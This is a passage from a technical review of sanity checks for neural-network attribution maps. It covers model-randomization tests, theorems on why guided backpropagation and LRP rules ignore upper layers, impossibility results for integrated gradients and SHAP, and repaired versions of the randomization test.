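| PatternNet | Replaces the weights with estimates of where the signal lies in the data | Yes | Partial theory and measurement |
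| PatternAttribution | Multiplies the weights by those estimates | Yes, more slowly | Measurement |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Removes negative or weak signals | Yes | Measurement, plus the analysis by Nie and colleagues for the first two |
| LRP with the plain rule | Equivalent to gradient times input in these networks | No | Theory and measurement |
| DeepLIFT | Lets positive and negative scores affect each other | No | Measurement |

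All the converging methods except α5β4 reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The median similarity for α1β0 was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the true class with its map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical, which makes them useless for finding out why a model confused the two animals.

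Sixt and colleagues tested their explanation for the convergence on DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative scores separate, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. The researchers predicted that DeepLIFT would converge without this crossover, and it did when they removed it.

The proofs explain why methods fail, which the 2018 experiments could not do by showing failures on certain networks. An engineer who knows the cause can examine the backward rule of an untested method and predict a failure before computing any maps. The 2018 experiments did not include LRP's positive rule, for instance.

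Sixt and colleagues also suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed the problem. It is easy to blame the network for a strange map when there is no known correct explanation to compare it with, and most of the usual test images contain only one kind of object. They think that some uses may not be affected much. For example, in brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, local detail is enough to predict the disease, and the scan contains no evidence for a competing diagnosis.

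### Where trained networks depart from the assumptions

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) give a single explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and LRP. They argue that all three remove negative terms, which pulls the map towards the input. Their version of the image-rebuilding theorem requires only that weights point in every direction equally often, not that they be normally distributed. Trained weights don't meet even this weaker condition. The filters in a trained VGG-16 were more alike and varied more in length than those in a random one. Its maps also matched the input less closely, losing background such as leaves and branches.

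Zheng and colleagues also challenge the rank-one account. They reason that if the upper layers had no influence, changing their weights should not affect the map. Randomizing those weights left the map much the same, but setting most of them to zero removed much of its content. This is good evidence against the claim that upper layers never matter, but weaker evidence against the theorem, which excludes columns of zeros and columns at right angles. Setting most of the weights to zero can produce both. In debugging, these methods might therefore reveal a layer whose weights are mostly zero but miss one whose weights are random.

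In practice, many LRP users apply different rules to different layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes one such composite, which uses the small-constant rule near the output and the γ rule in the middle layers. The γ parameter sets how much extra weight positive contributions get. Sixt and colleagues tested a composite that used α1β0 or α2β1 in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed how bright each region of the maps was, but not the details within a region. On ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem.

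The theorem does not cover the γ rule at its usual setting of 0.25, because the rule still counts negative contributions. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) treats suppressing negative contributions in the lower layers as an advantage, because it preserves the signs that the small-constant rule has assigned near the output. An engineer might reasonably use such a map to find the region that mattered, but should be cautious about interpreting its fine detail.

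### Replies from LRP's authors

Several of the researchers who introduced LRP responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They say Sixt and colleagues recommended discarding methods that score poorly on the randomization test. They object to this, arguing that some similarity between explanations before and after randomization is correct. The rank-one theorem does not depend on the test, so these objections do not apply to it.

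*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) addresses the insensitivity to class more directly. Samek co-developed LRP. The paper points out that an ordinary image classifier processes a picture in the same way for every class until the output layer, so similar maps for different classes are no surprise, and demanding different ones may be "a slightly overstated goal". This is fair for the lower layers. But an engineer who asks why the network chose "cat" over "dog" is also asking about the output layer, and a map that leaves it out cannot explain that choice.

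Arras and colleagues also object to tests that alter the model. Their objection applies to randomizing the weights, but not to the cosine measurement, which changes neither the weights nor the image. The cosine measurement's weakness is that it starts from random scores, which are unlike those a user would supply, although comparing real classes gave the same result.

Their own test used a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as the colour of a particular cube. LRP generally placed more of its score on the right object than the other methods did, and it did best with the α1β0 rule in every hidden layer. This is compatible with the theorem because the matrices Z depend on the network's internal activity, which changes with the question. The single direction c can therefore point to the right cube, even though the map could be the same for the answers "red"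 and "blue".

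## Why passing does not show that a map is faithful

The plain gradient passes the randomization tests, and the rank-one theorem does not apply to it. This doesn't show that gradient maps are trustworthy, because the tests only compare maps with each other, not with the model.

If a method E passes the parameter randomization test, its map for the trained model f differs from its map for one kind of faulty model g:

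E(x, f) ≠ E(x, g), where g is f with random weights

To be faithful, the scores in E(x, f) must match what f responds to at x. Showing that the map differs from another one does not establish this, just as a bathroom scale that reads ten kilos too high still gives different readings for people of different weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet.

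### Two wrong methods that pass

Suppose a program turns a network's weights into a single number, uses it to seed a random number generator, and returns the output as an attribution map. The same network always gets the same map, so the map looks like a property of the network. Changing one weight changes the seed and therefore every score. The maps of the trained and randomized networks are unrelated, with a rank correlation of about zero, so the method passes the randomization test. Researchers later proved that some versions of the test give noise the best possible score.

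This noise would also meet one requirement for debugging, because it always changes when the weights change, and a map has to do that to reveal damaged weights. It works like a checksum, the short code that shows whether a file has been altered, but the noise contains no information about which features matter.

A person would probably reject the noise on sight. The procedure that returns (w₂, w₁) in place of the gradient (w₁, w₂) is harder to catch. Here it is on a linear model with trained weights (3, 0) and random weights (−1, 2):

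| Method | Map of the trained model | Map of the random model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0) | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| Gradient with the scores swapped | (0, 3) | (2, −1) | −1 |

The swapped method passes exactly as the gradient does, even though it identifies the wrong feature. Taking absolute values first doesn't help, since both correlations are still −1. The test misses the error because the swap moves the scores in both maps in the same way, so the comparison between them doesn't change. SSIM has the same weakness. If a bug mirrored every heat map left to right, SSIM would still compare matching windows, and the buggy code would get the same similarity scores as the correct code.

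Established attribution methods often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two maps disagree, knowing that both methods pass a sanity check does not settle which map to use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports that the gradient and guided backpropagation both pass on its specially designed tasks, and concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. When Binder and colleagues used a different kind of test, covering up parts of images, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient.

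### What integrated gradients and SHAP can miss

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on every attribution method that is both complete and linear. These include some of the most widely used methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a reference such as a baseline. It is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their separate maps.

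Two models with a single feature are enough to show the difficulty:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method has to give x a score of 1 in both. Integrated gradients gets there by averaging the slope along the way. For f, the slope is 1 throughout. For g, it falls steadily from 4 to −2, and the average is again 1. But near the input the two models behave in opposite ways:

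| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.77 |

A small increase in x raises the output of f but not of g. Since the two models have identical maps, any way of reading the maps to predict this effect gives the wrong answer for one of the models. The same argument rules out guided backpropagation for finding faults in the upper layers, but here it applies to a method whose signed scores change greatly when the weights are randomized.

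The problem remains when a model has more features. If the model adds up separate functions of its features, integrated gradients scores each feature by the net change in its function, so a rise and a later fall can cancel out in any feature's score.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem generalizes this. It treats the map as evidence for answering a yes-or-no question about the model. A user has one success rate when the correct answer is yes and another when it is no. Someone who ignores the map and says "yes" 70% of the time has rates of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, no rule for reading a complete and linear map can guarantee a higher total. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere, so the total change reveals it.

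The questions covered include algorithmic recourse, which means telling a person what to change to get a different decision. If x were an applicant's salary and g a bank's model, the applicant would take a score of 1 as advice to earn more, and following it would lead to a worse result.

A map can also fail to show whether a model relies on a spurious signal, which matters more for debugging. Let x be the brightness of a hospital tag, with 1 for the actual X-ray and 0 for the baseline, and let the model be k(x) = 4x − 4x². The output is 0 at both values, so the tag gets a score of 0, as it would if the model ignored it. Yet dimming the tag from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36.

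Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly. For f and g, comparing the outputs at 1 and 1.1 is enough. Testing a network with many features requires many altered inputs, and the engineer must already know what to ask about. An attribution map can still suggest which feature to suspect, and direct evaluation can then test that suspicion.

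The theorem shows that some models in the class defeat the method, which rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training usually produces such models. The score of 1 is also correct if the question is how much the output has changed from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey defend attribution in this way. They argue that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions, and they want researchers to report those assumptions with the map. This is reasonable as long as the assumptions fit the engineer's question. For g, an engineer who knows both the score and the baseline still doesn't know that the output is falling.

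Switching to another complete and linear method is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that the usual axioms tend to lead to similar attributions. The theorem does not cover the gradient, which is not complete, and in the example the gradient correctly gives 1 for f and −2 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a positive result for the gradient. According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, eight popular methods, including the gradient, LIME and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function, but they differ in the range of inputs the approximation covers and in how they measure its error. An engineer who knows what size of input change matters can choose a method on that basis.

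### How far a correct gradient reaches

The gradient is exactly right about infinitely small changes, but it may say nothing about changes of any practical size. Consider

h(x) = x + 0.001 sin(5000x)

This function never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope at 0 is 6. Changing the plus sign to a minus makes the slope −4. Both gradients are correct, but neither helps predict that the output rises by about 0.1 when x rises from 0 to 0.1.

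Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove general results of this kind for models of tabular data. They ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. Before seeing the explanation, the person must consider every model in some class that makes the observed prediction. Afterwards, only the models with the same explanation remain. They call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one model, and informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

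An explanation can pass a randomization test and still be uninformative. The test can catch explanations that ignore the model, which are trivial because they rule nothing out. But an explanation that just repeats the model's output is also trivial, even though it depends on the weights and is in a sense perfectly faithful.

If the person knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at x is non-trivial but not informative. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take any function that makes the right prediction at x and fits random labels well at a sample of other points. They change it only within a tiny region around x, so that its gradient at x matches the observed one. Its values at the other points stay the same, so the functions that remain possible can fit random labels just as well as before the gradient was known. SHAP scores are also uninformative if the model could be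 any decision tree.

Some restrictions on the model reverse these results. If the model is linear, its output and gradient at one input determine it completely. Gradients are also informative for functions whose slope and curvature are small enough, and SHAP scores are informative for shallow decision trees. The results also reverse if the developer can vouch that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

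Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additional information, current explanations of single predictions are meaningless. That may be true for an outside auditor who receives one explanation and cannot inspect the model. An engineer with access to the model can compute the gradient at nearby inputs to check whether it is stable. For h, the gradient would swing between −4 and 6, so the engineer would know not to rely on any one value.

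### Adding the same function to every class score

So far, "the output" has been a single number, but a classifier produces a score for each class, usually called a logit. A function named softmax then turns the scores f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding an arbitrary function of the image to all the class scores therefore leaves every probability unchanged, but changes the gradient of each class score by the gradient of that function.

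Take a network with two classes and two pixels, and add 5x₂ to both scores. At the input (1, 1):

| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" score | 3x₁ = 3 | 3x₁ + 5x₂ = 8 |
| "Dog" score | 0 | 5x₂ = 5 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Gradient of the "cat" score | (3, 0) | (3, 5) |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every image. In the altered one, the gradient map ranks x₂ above x₁, although x₂ has no effect on any prediction. The map is faithful to the "cat" score, but an engineer who wants to know why the network scores "cat" higher than "dog" would look at the wrong pixel. The randomization test would not reveal this, because both networks' gradients change when their weights do.

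*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. Altering the network without changing its probabilities badly distorted the Grad-CAM maps calculated from the class scores, which then highlighted the upper left corner of the image. The maps calculated from the probabilities did not change.

Someone altered that network on purpose. Nothing in ordinary training obviously pushes a network towards such an addition, but the usual training loss doesn't push against one either, because it depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why gradient maps of ordinary networks still look so orderly, and showed that a class score can also serve as a rough model of what images of that class look like. On this reading, the gradient indicates which changes would make the image more typical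 of its class, rather than what makes the network choose that class.

To test the idea, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra training term that brought this implicit image model closer to the real images. The gradient maps became more structured and more useful as explanations, while making the match worse had the opposite effect. The network with the clearer maps was also less accurate, at about 72% compared with 78% without the extra term. A map that clearly outlines a cat may therefore reflect what the network has learned about how cats look in general, and little about how it distinguishes them from dogs.

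At least for a choice between two classes, subtracting one class score from the other before taking the gradient solves the softmax problem. The subtraction removes whatever was added to both scores, so both networks in the table get (3, 0). The gradient of a probability works too, although it shrinks towards zero when the network is nearly certain. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise recommend that perturbation tests measure changes in probability or accuracy, not in the class scores. None of these methods protects against tiny ripples like those in h, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that even gradients of the loss can differ greatly between networks whose losses are almost the same.

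### Features that cancel noise

A map can match the model exactly and still mislead someone who takes a high score to mean that the feature predicts the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model will compare a patient's reading with what is normal for their age. Age is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical link with the label but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

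*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example with two features. The label z is 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus a disturbance, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the disturbance alone, x₂ = η. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so both features get scores of the same size, although x₂ on its own predicts the label no better than chance.

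The suppressor's score can even be larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. Wilming and colleagues derive the best linear classifier for a version in which the two features share only part of their noise. With their illustrative noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 gives weights of about 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP among the other methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. Simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) produced the same result for many of these methods. The paper cautions that the practical effect is hard to estimate and may vary widely between fields.

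Whether these scores are wrong depends on what they are supposed to mean. The next table shows two ways to increase x₂ in the model x₁ − x₂:

| Situation | z | η | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The disturbance itself grows | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Someone edits only x₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The model responds to an edit of x₂, so the gradient is faithful in the sense used here. But when the disturbance grows in the real world, both features change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may only want to know which features the model uses, for instance to drop the unused ones, and that most attribution methods aim to show this. They object to drawing further conclusions from the answer.

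If a hospital tag scores highly in an attribution map, the network may be using it as a shortcut to the diagnosis, which is a fault. But the tag might also identify the scanner, and the network might use it to correct for that scanner's brightness. That may be good practice, and an engineer who erased the tags would then make the network worse. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute, or using it to remove the attribute's influence from another feature. The attribution map alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the difference lies in how the features are related in the data.

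Haufe and colleagues favour methods that take the data into account. One of these, Pattern, scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. For the model x₁ − x₂, the scores are (1, 0), as they would want. PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend the idea to non-linear models.

For debugging, however, Pattern has the opposite problem. The model 3x₁ + 0x₂ ignores x₂, but Pattern still gives x₂ a non-zero score if it is correlated with x₁. An engineer could then blame a hospital tag that the network never uses. It seems safer to check separately whether editing the tag changes the output and whether the tag predicts the diagnosis in the training data, since a shortcut requires both.

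Correlated features also limit what a ranking can show about a set of models. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the training data, then 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ fit that data equally well, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and order every pair of features. An engineer debugging one model can give up the requirement that rankings stay the same across models, since the three models respond to the features differently. The paper proposes averaging the scores over many models, which makes the ranking more stable, but the result no longer describes the one model the engineer has to fix.

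## Why randomization scores can mislead

The similarity between attribution maps from before and after randomization depends partly on the attribution method. It also depends on the content of the images, the similarity measure, which layers are randomized and whether the scores keep their signs. When other researchers reran the 2018 experiments with different choices, some of the results reversed.

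### Keeping the signs

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) first reported their findings in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They claimed that networks with random weights produce much the same attribution maps as trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) checked the claim for integrated gradients, a method they had helped to invent. They randomized a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, layer by layer, and averaged the results over 50 images. The rank correlation between the original and randomized networks' attributions stayed high when they used absolute values, but dropped to zero when they kept the signs.

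They traced the high correlation mainly to the black background. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the weights, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, so the maps of any two networks agree on most of it. It is easy to work out how much this matters. Suppose a share p of the pixels score zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is

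r = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are, although the two networks have nothing in common.

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels, and the correlation of absolute values fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized and stayed there. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the input. When they multiplied the images by random vectors, with no network involved, the average correlation was 0.42. Integrated gradients can therefore score no lower than about 0.4 on this measure, and a reader who expects zero will wrongly conclude that the method is faulty.

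Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy, only that the experiment did not show it to be untrustworthy. They studied one method on one dataset, but the 2018 conference paper, which came after their note, reports signed results for ImageNet that agree with theirs.

The signs matter for pictures too. When Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative attribution scores separately, parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network became random, and the scores no longer followed whole pen strokes. The sum of the attribution scores also shrank towards zero, along with the network's score for the correct digit. A heat map of absolute values, rescaled to a fixed range, hides these changes. An engineer who uses integrated gradients should keep the signs and print the total next to the picture.

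### Images in which a random network can be right

Two maps can also look alike because both are correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, since the rest of the image is blank. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld make this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suspect that it also applies to ImageNet, where many photographs show a single object in the centre.

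They set out the problem as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. T is the task, meaning a collection of images with their labels. X is the image, M is the choice between the trained and the random model, and S is the resulting map. The arrows are

T → M, T → X, X → S and M → S

The test is supposed to measure the effect of M on S. But there is a second route between them, M ← T → X → S, because the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Statisticians call this a back-door path. To deal with it, Yona and Greenfeld compute the change in the map for each task separately and take a weighted average:

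Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is the model trained on task t and M′ is the random model. If Λ(x) is not zero, the method is sensitive to the model.

The causal graph contributes less to the argument than it seems to, because both maps explain the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the back-door path. The argument depends on the sum over tasks, because the same image can belong to several tasks, and a method whose map barely changes on one may change a lot on another.

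Yona and Greenfeld showed this with MNIST digits. They deleted the bottom half of about half the images and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. For a whole digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. With the same method and image, but a network trained to name the digit, the two maps looked nearly the same.

In the next experiment, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, both with 99% accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps both highlighted the object relevant to each network's task.

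The last experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, the other came from a group that included baboon and payphone, and the label was always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld took an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on these pairs, until it reached about 77% accuracy. For a picture of an espresso beside a baboon, both methods then highlighted only the espresso. They had highlighted both photographs before the further training, and they also did so when the network's weights were random.

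These results show that guided backpropagation can reveal which of two objects a network uses, so its explanations depend at least partly on the model. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, and the compared networks differ in all their layers. The results are compatible with the proofs that guided backpropagation depends little on the upper layers, because a network that has learned to disregard baboons may filter them out in its lower layers. Guided backpropagation might help an engineer whose network relies on the wrong object, but probably not one whose network mistakes an espresso for an acorn.

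### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with an occlusion test, which hides the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found regions that mattered more to the prediction than those found by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, but they did worse than these three methods in the randomization test.

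Occlusion tests have flaws of their own, so this disagreement does not show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues found part of the explanation in the formula for SSIM. For two matching patches of the maps, it is

SSIM = (2mn + C₁)/(m² + n² + C₁) × (2c + C₂)/(u + v + C₂)

where m and n are the average scores in the two patches, u and v are their variances, and c is their covariance, which is positive when the scores rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants.

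A low SSIM counts as a good result in the randomization test. As long as c is not negative, the second fraction is smallest when c = 0, which is what unrelated noise gives on average. For example, with u = v = 0.1 and C₂ = 0.001, the fraction is about 0.5 if the patches still share half their variation after randomization (c = 0.05), but about 0.005 if they are pure noise. Binder and colleagues prove that noise also gets the best score on rank correlation and on a measure that uses squared differences, so switching to either of these does not solve the problem.

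Adding noise to attribution maps can improve a method's randomization score. Suppose an accurate method's maps from before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.6 because the two networks have something in common. If we then add independent random noise to every map, with the same variance as the map, the correlation falls to 0.3. The method now appears more sensitive to the weights, although its maps have become worse.

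Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise. The plain gradient's good results in 2018 may therefore come partly from its sensitivity to the weights and partly from this noisy appearance, and the score cannot separate the two.

### What stays the same when the upper layers are random

The cascade begins at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers keep their learned weights. Write the network as

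f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers and g for the upper ones. If φ ignores a feature, so does the whole network, whatever weights g has. For example, if φ(x) = 3x₁ + 0x₂, then x₂ has no effect on the output before or after g becomes random, and a faithful map gives it a score of zero both times. A method that changed this score would do better on the test and would be wrong.

Binder and colleagues kept the layers of VGG-16 up to the twelfth and randomized the rest five times. In the LRP maps, a lake, some grass and a patch of skin scored low whether the upper layers were trained or random, while the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick scored high in both cases. The same plain surfaces also scored low when the team explained the activity of the twelfth layer without the layers above it. Much of the pattern therefore comes from layers that had not been randomized.

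Parts of the image that produce large activations in the lower layers also tend to keep large scores. To see why, take a single unit whose incoming weights are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Some of its inputs are large, and each of these is at least K times as big as any of the small ones. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution to the unit, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

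P = ½ − (1/π) arctan(K√(L/S))

where L and S are the numbers of large and small inputs.

| How much larger (K) | Small inputs for each large one (S/L) | Upper limit on P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 4 | 12% |
| 5 | 25 | 25% |

Random weights are therefore unlikely to overturn a fivefold difference in activation, unless the small inputs greatly outnumber the large ones. Binder and colleagues prove this for one unit and argue from their pictures that whole networks behave similarly. They also estimated the probabilities from real activations in three trained networks, and most were low.

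The step from activations to scores holds for methods that measure contributions, such as gradient times input, Shapley values and some forms of LRP, but not for the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity. Even for contribution methods, the signs of the scores can change, since a random weight is as likely to be negative as positive. After randomization, a faithful map may therefore keep the same bright regions while the signs within them change, which is another reason to compare signed scores.

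Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Randomizing that layer changes only what goes through it. If 8 points of a class score come through the skip connection and 2 through the layer, random weights might turn the 2 into −1, but the 8 would remain. Binder and colleagues randomized a layer near the output of ResNet-34, a 34-layer network with skip connections. The class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, and the LRP maps hardly changed, as they should when the network is still doing nearly the same thing.

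### Using the test as a yes-or-no check

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on an attribution map, but that nobody should use it to rank the methods that pass. They accept the principle behind it, that changing a model's weights should change both its behaviour and its explanations. In their view, a similarity score of 0.2 is no better than one of 0.4, because the method with the lower score may be more sensitive to the weights or may just be noisier.

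This seems right, but it doesn't settle what counts as a "no". A map that stays identical clearly fails, but one that stays similar may be correct because the network has not changed much, or it may omit what did change. Both are probably true of guided backpropagation, since Binder and colleagues' arguments justify some of the similarity but don't invalidate the proofs about its rule for passing signals back. To interpret a similar map, an engineer has to know how much the network's behaviour changed, which the similarity score does not measure.

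The team suggests that researchers could make the score more meaningful by comparing only the features that the lower layers respond to, or by subtracting the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Both methods must be adapted to each network design, so there would no longer be one simple test for all networks. The team also points out that starting the randomization from the input layer would remove the strongly activated features that otherwise survive.

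Binder and colleagues also object that a network with random upper layers is unlike anything people would deploy. The objection is fair when the test is used to choose an explanation method for a good model. It is weaker for debugging, where an engineer may well have a model in which a coding error has reset some layers.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Two of them had worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues. Their first version, Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for "model parameter randomisation test"), removes some of the noise before comparing the maps:

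1. Make N copies of an image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute the trained network's map for every copy, and average them.
3. Randomize some of the network's layers, compute the maps of the same copies, and average those.
4. Calculate the similarity of the two averages, then randomize more layers and repeat.

The paper's experiments randomized the layer nearest the input first, which avoids keeping learned lower layers under random upper ones. The paper recommends 50 copies because results changed little with more.

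They compared seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. With averaging, gradient and SmoothGrad explanations were noticeably more similar to their randomized versions, so noise had made these methods look more sensitive to randomization than they were. Scores for guided backpropagation and LRP's positive rule hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise explains only about a tenth of the difference between methods.

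Averaging also has a drawback, because this version tests a cleaner map than the noisy one an engineer gets from plain gradients. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not represent the method as people use it.

Their other version, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It asks how much more complicated the map becomes when every layer is random. A program sorts the scores of a map into bins and calculates the entropy,

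H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The entropy is low if most scores fall into one bin and high if they spread evenly. The test result is the relative increase,

q = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

Suppose a map has eight scores and the program uses four bins. The bins hold 5, 1, 1 and 1 scores with the trained network and 2 each with the random network. The entropy rises from 1.55 to 2 bits, so q is about 0.29. A method that always returns noise would have high entropy with both networks and a q near zero, so this version no longer gives it a good score.

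Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods and a random attribution, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The rankings differed greatly from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method ranked best on every task. The random attribution ranked lower than before, as it should, but in some settings LRP's small-constant rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it.

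The entropy calculation introduces a different weakness because it ignores where the scores are. Shuffling the pixels of a map does not change its entropy, so swapping the scores of a gradient map would go unnoticed, as it does in the original test. The test may also favour methods with clean maps. A speckled gradient map already has high entropy with the trained network, so its entropy has less room to rise, which could partly explain why guided backpropagation overtook it.

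To find out whether the repairs made the test more reliable, the team scored each version from 0 to 1. A version scores high if its results stay stable under tiny changes to the input or the model but react to large ones. Each of the two repaired versions beat the original in 12 of 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, and at least one of them beat it in every combination. However, many of the differences were within the margin of error, and no version scored above 0.74. The repairs seem to improve the test modestly, but it remains imprecise.

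In these experiments, every attribution method changed to some degree when the weights were randomized. All of them, including guided backpropagation, therefore pass the test if it is treated as a yes-or-no check of the whole network. This is the safest interpretation of the test, but it is also very weak. It can catch a procedure that ignores the model completely, such as an edge detector, but it gives little help in choosing between established methods.

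### Text classifiers and object detectors

The 2018 experiments used only image classifiers. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the cascade on BERT, a language model, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They compared integrated gradients with a version that does not multiply by the input.

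On photographs, removing the multiplication cut the SSIM after randomization by about half, and the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade. On text, both versions changed a lot, with a median cosine similarity close to zero. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients scores every number, and software adds up these scores to get one for the word. Positive and negative scores partly cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern survives. Word vectors also lack visible structure like the outline of a bird in a photograph.

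Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. Their choice of measure affects this conclusion, because they mainly used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also calculated rank correlation, which was typically near zero for both. The difference between text and images seems to lie more in how the maps look to people than in how much the rankings change. Their advice to compute a map both with and without multiplying by the input is still useful, because comparing the two shows an engineer how much of the map is simply the input.

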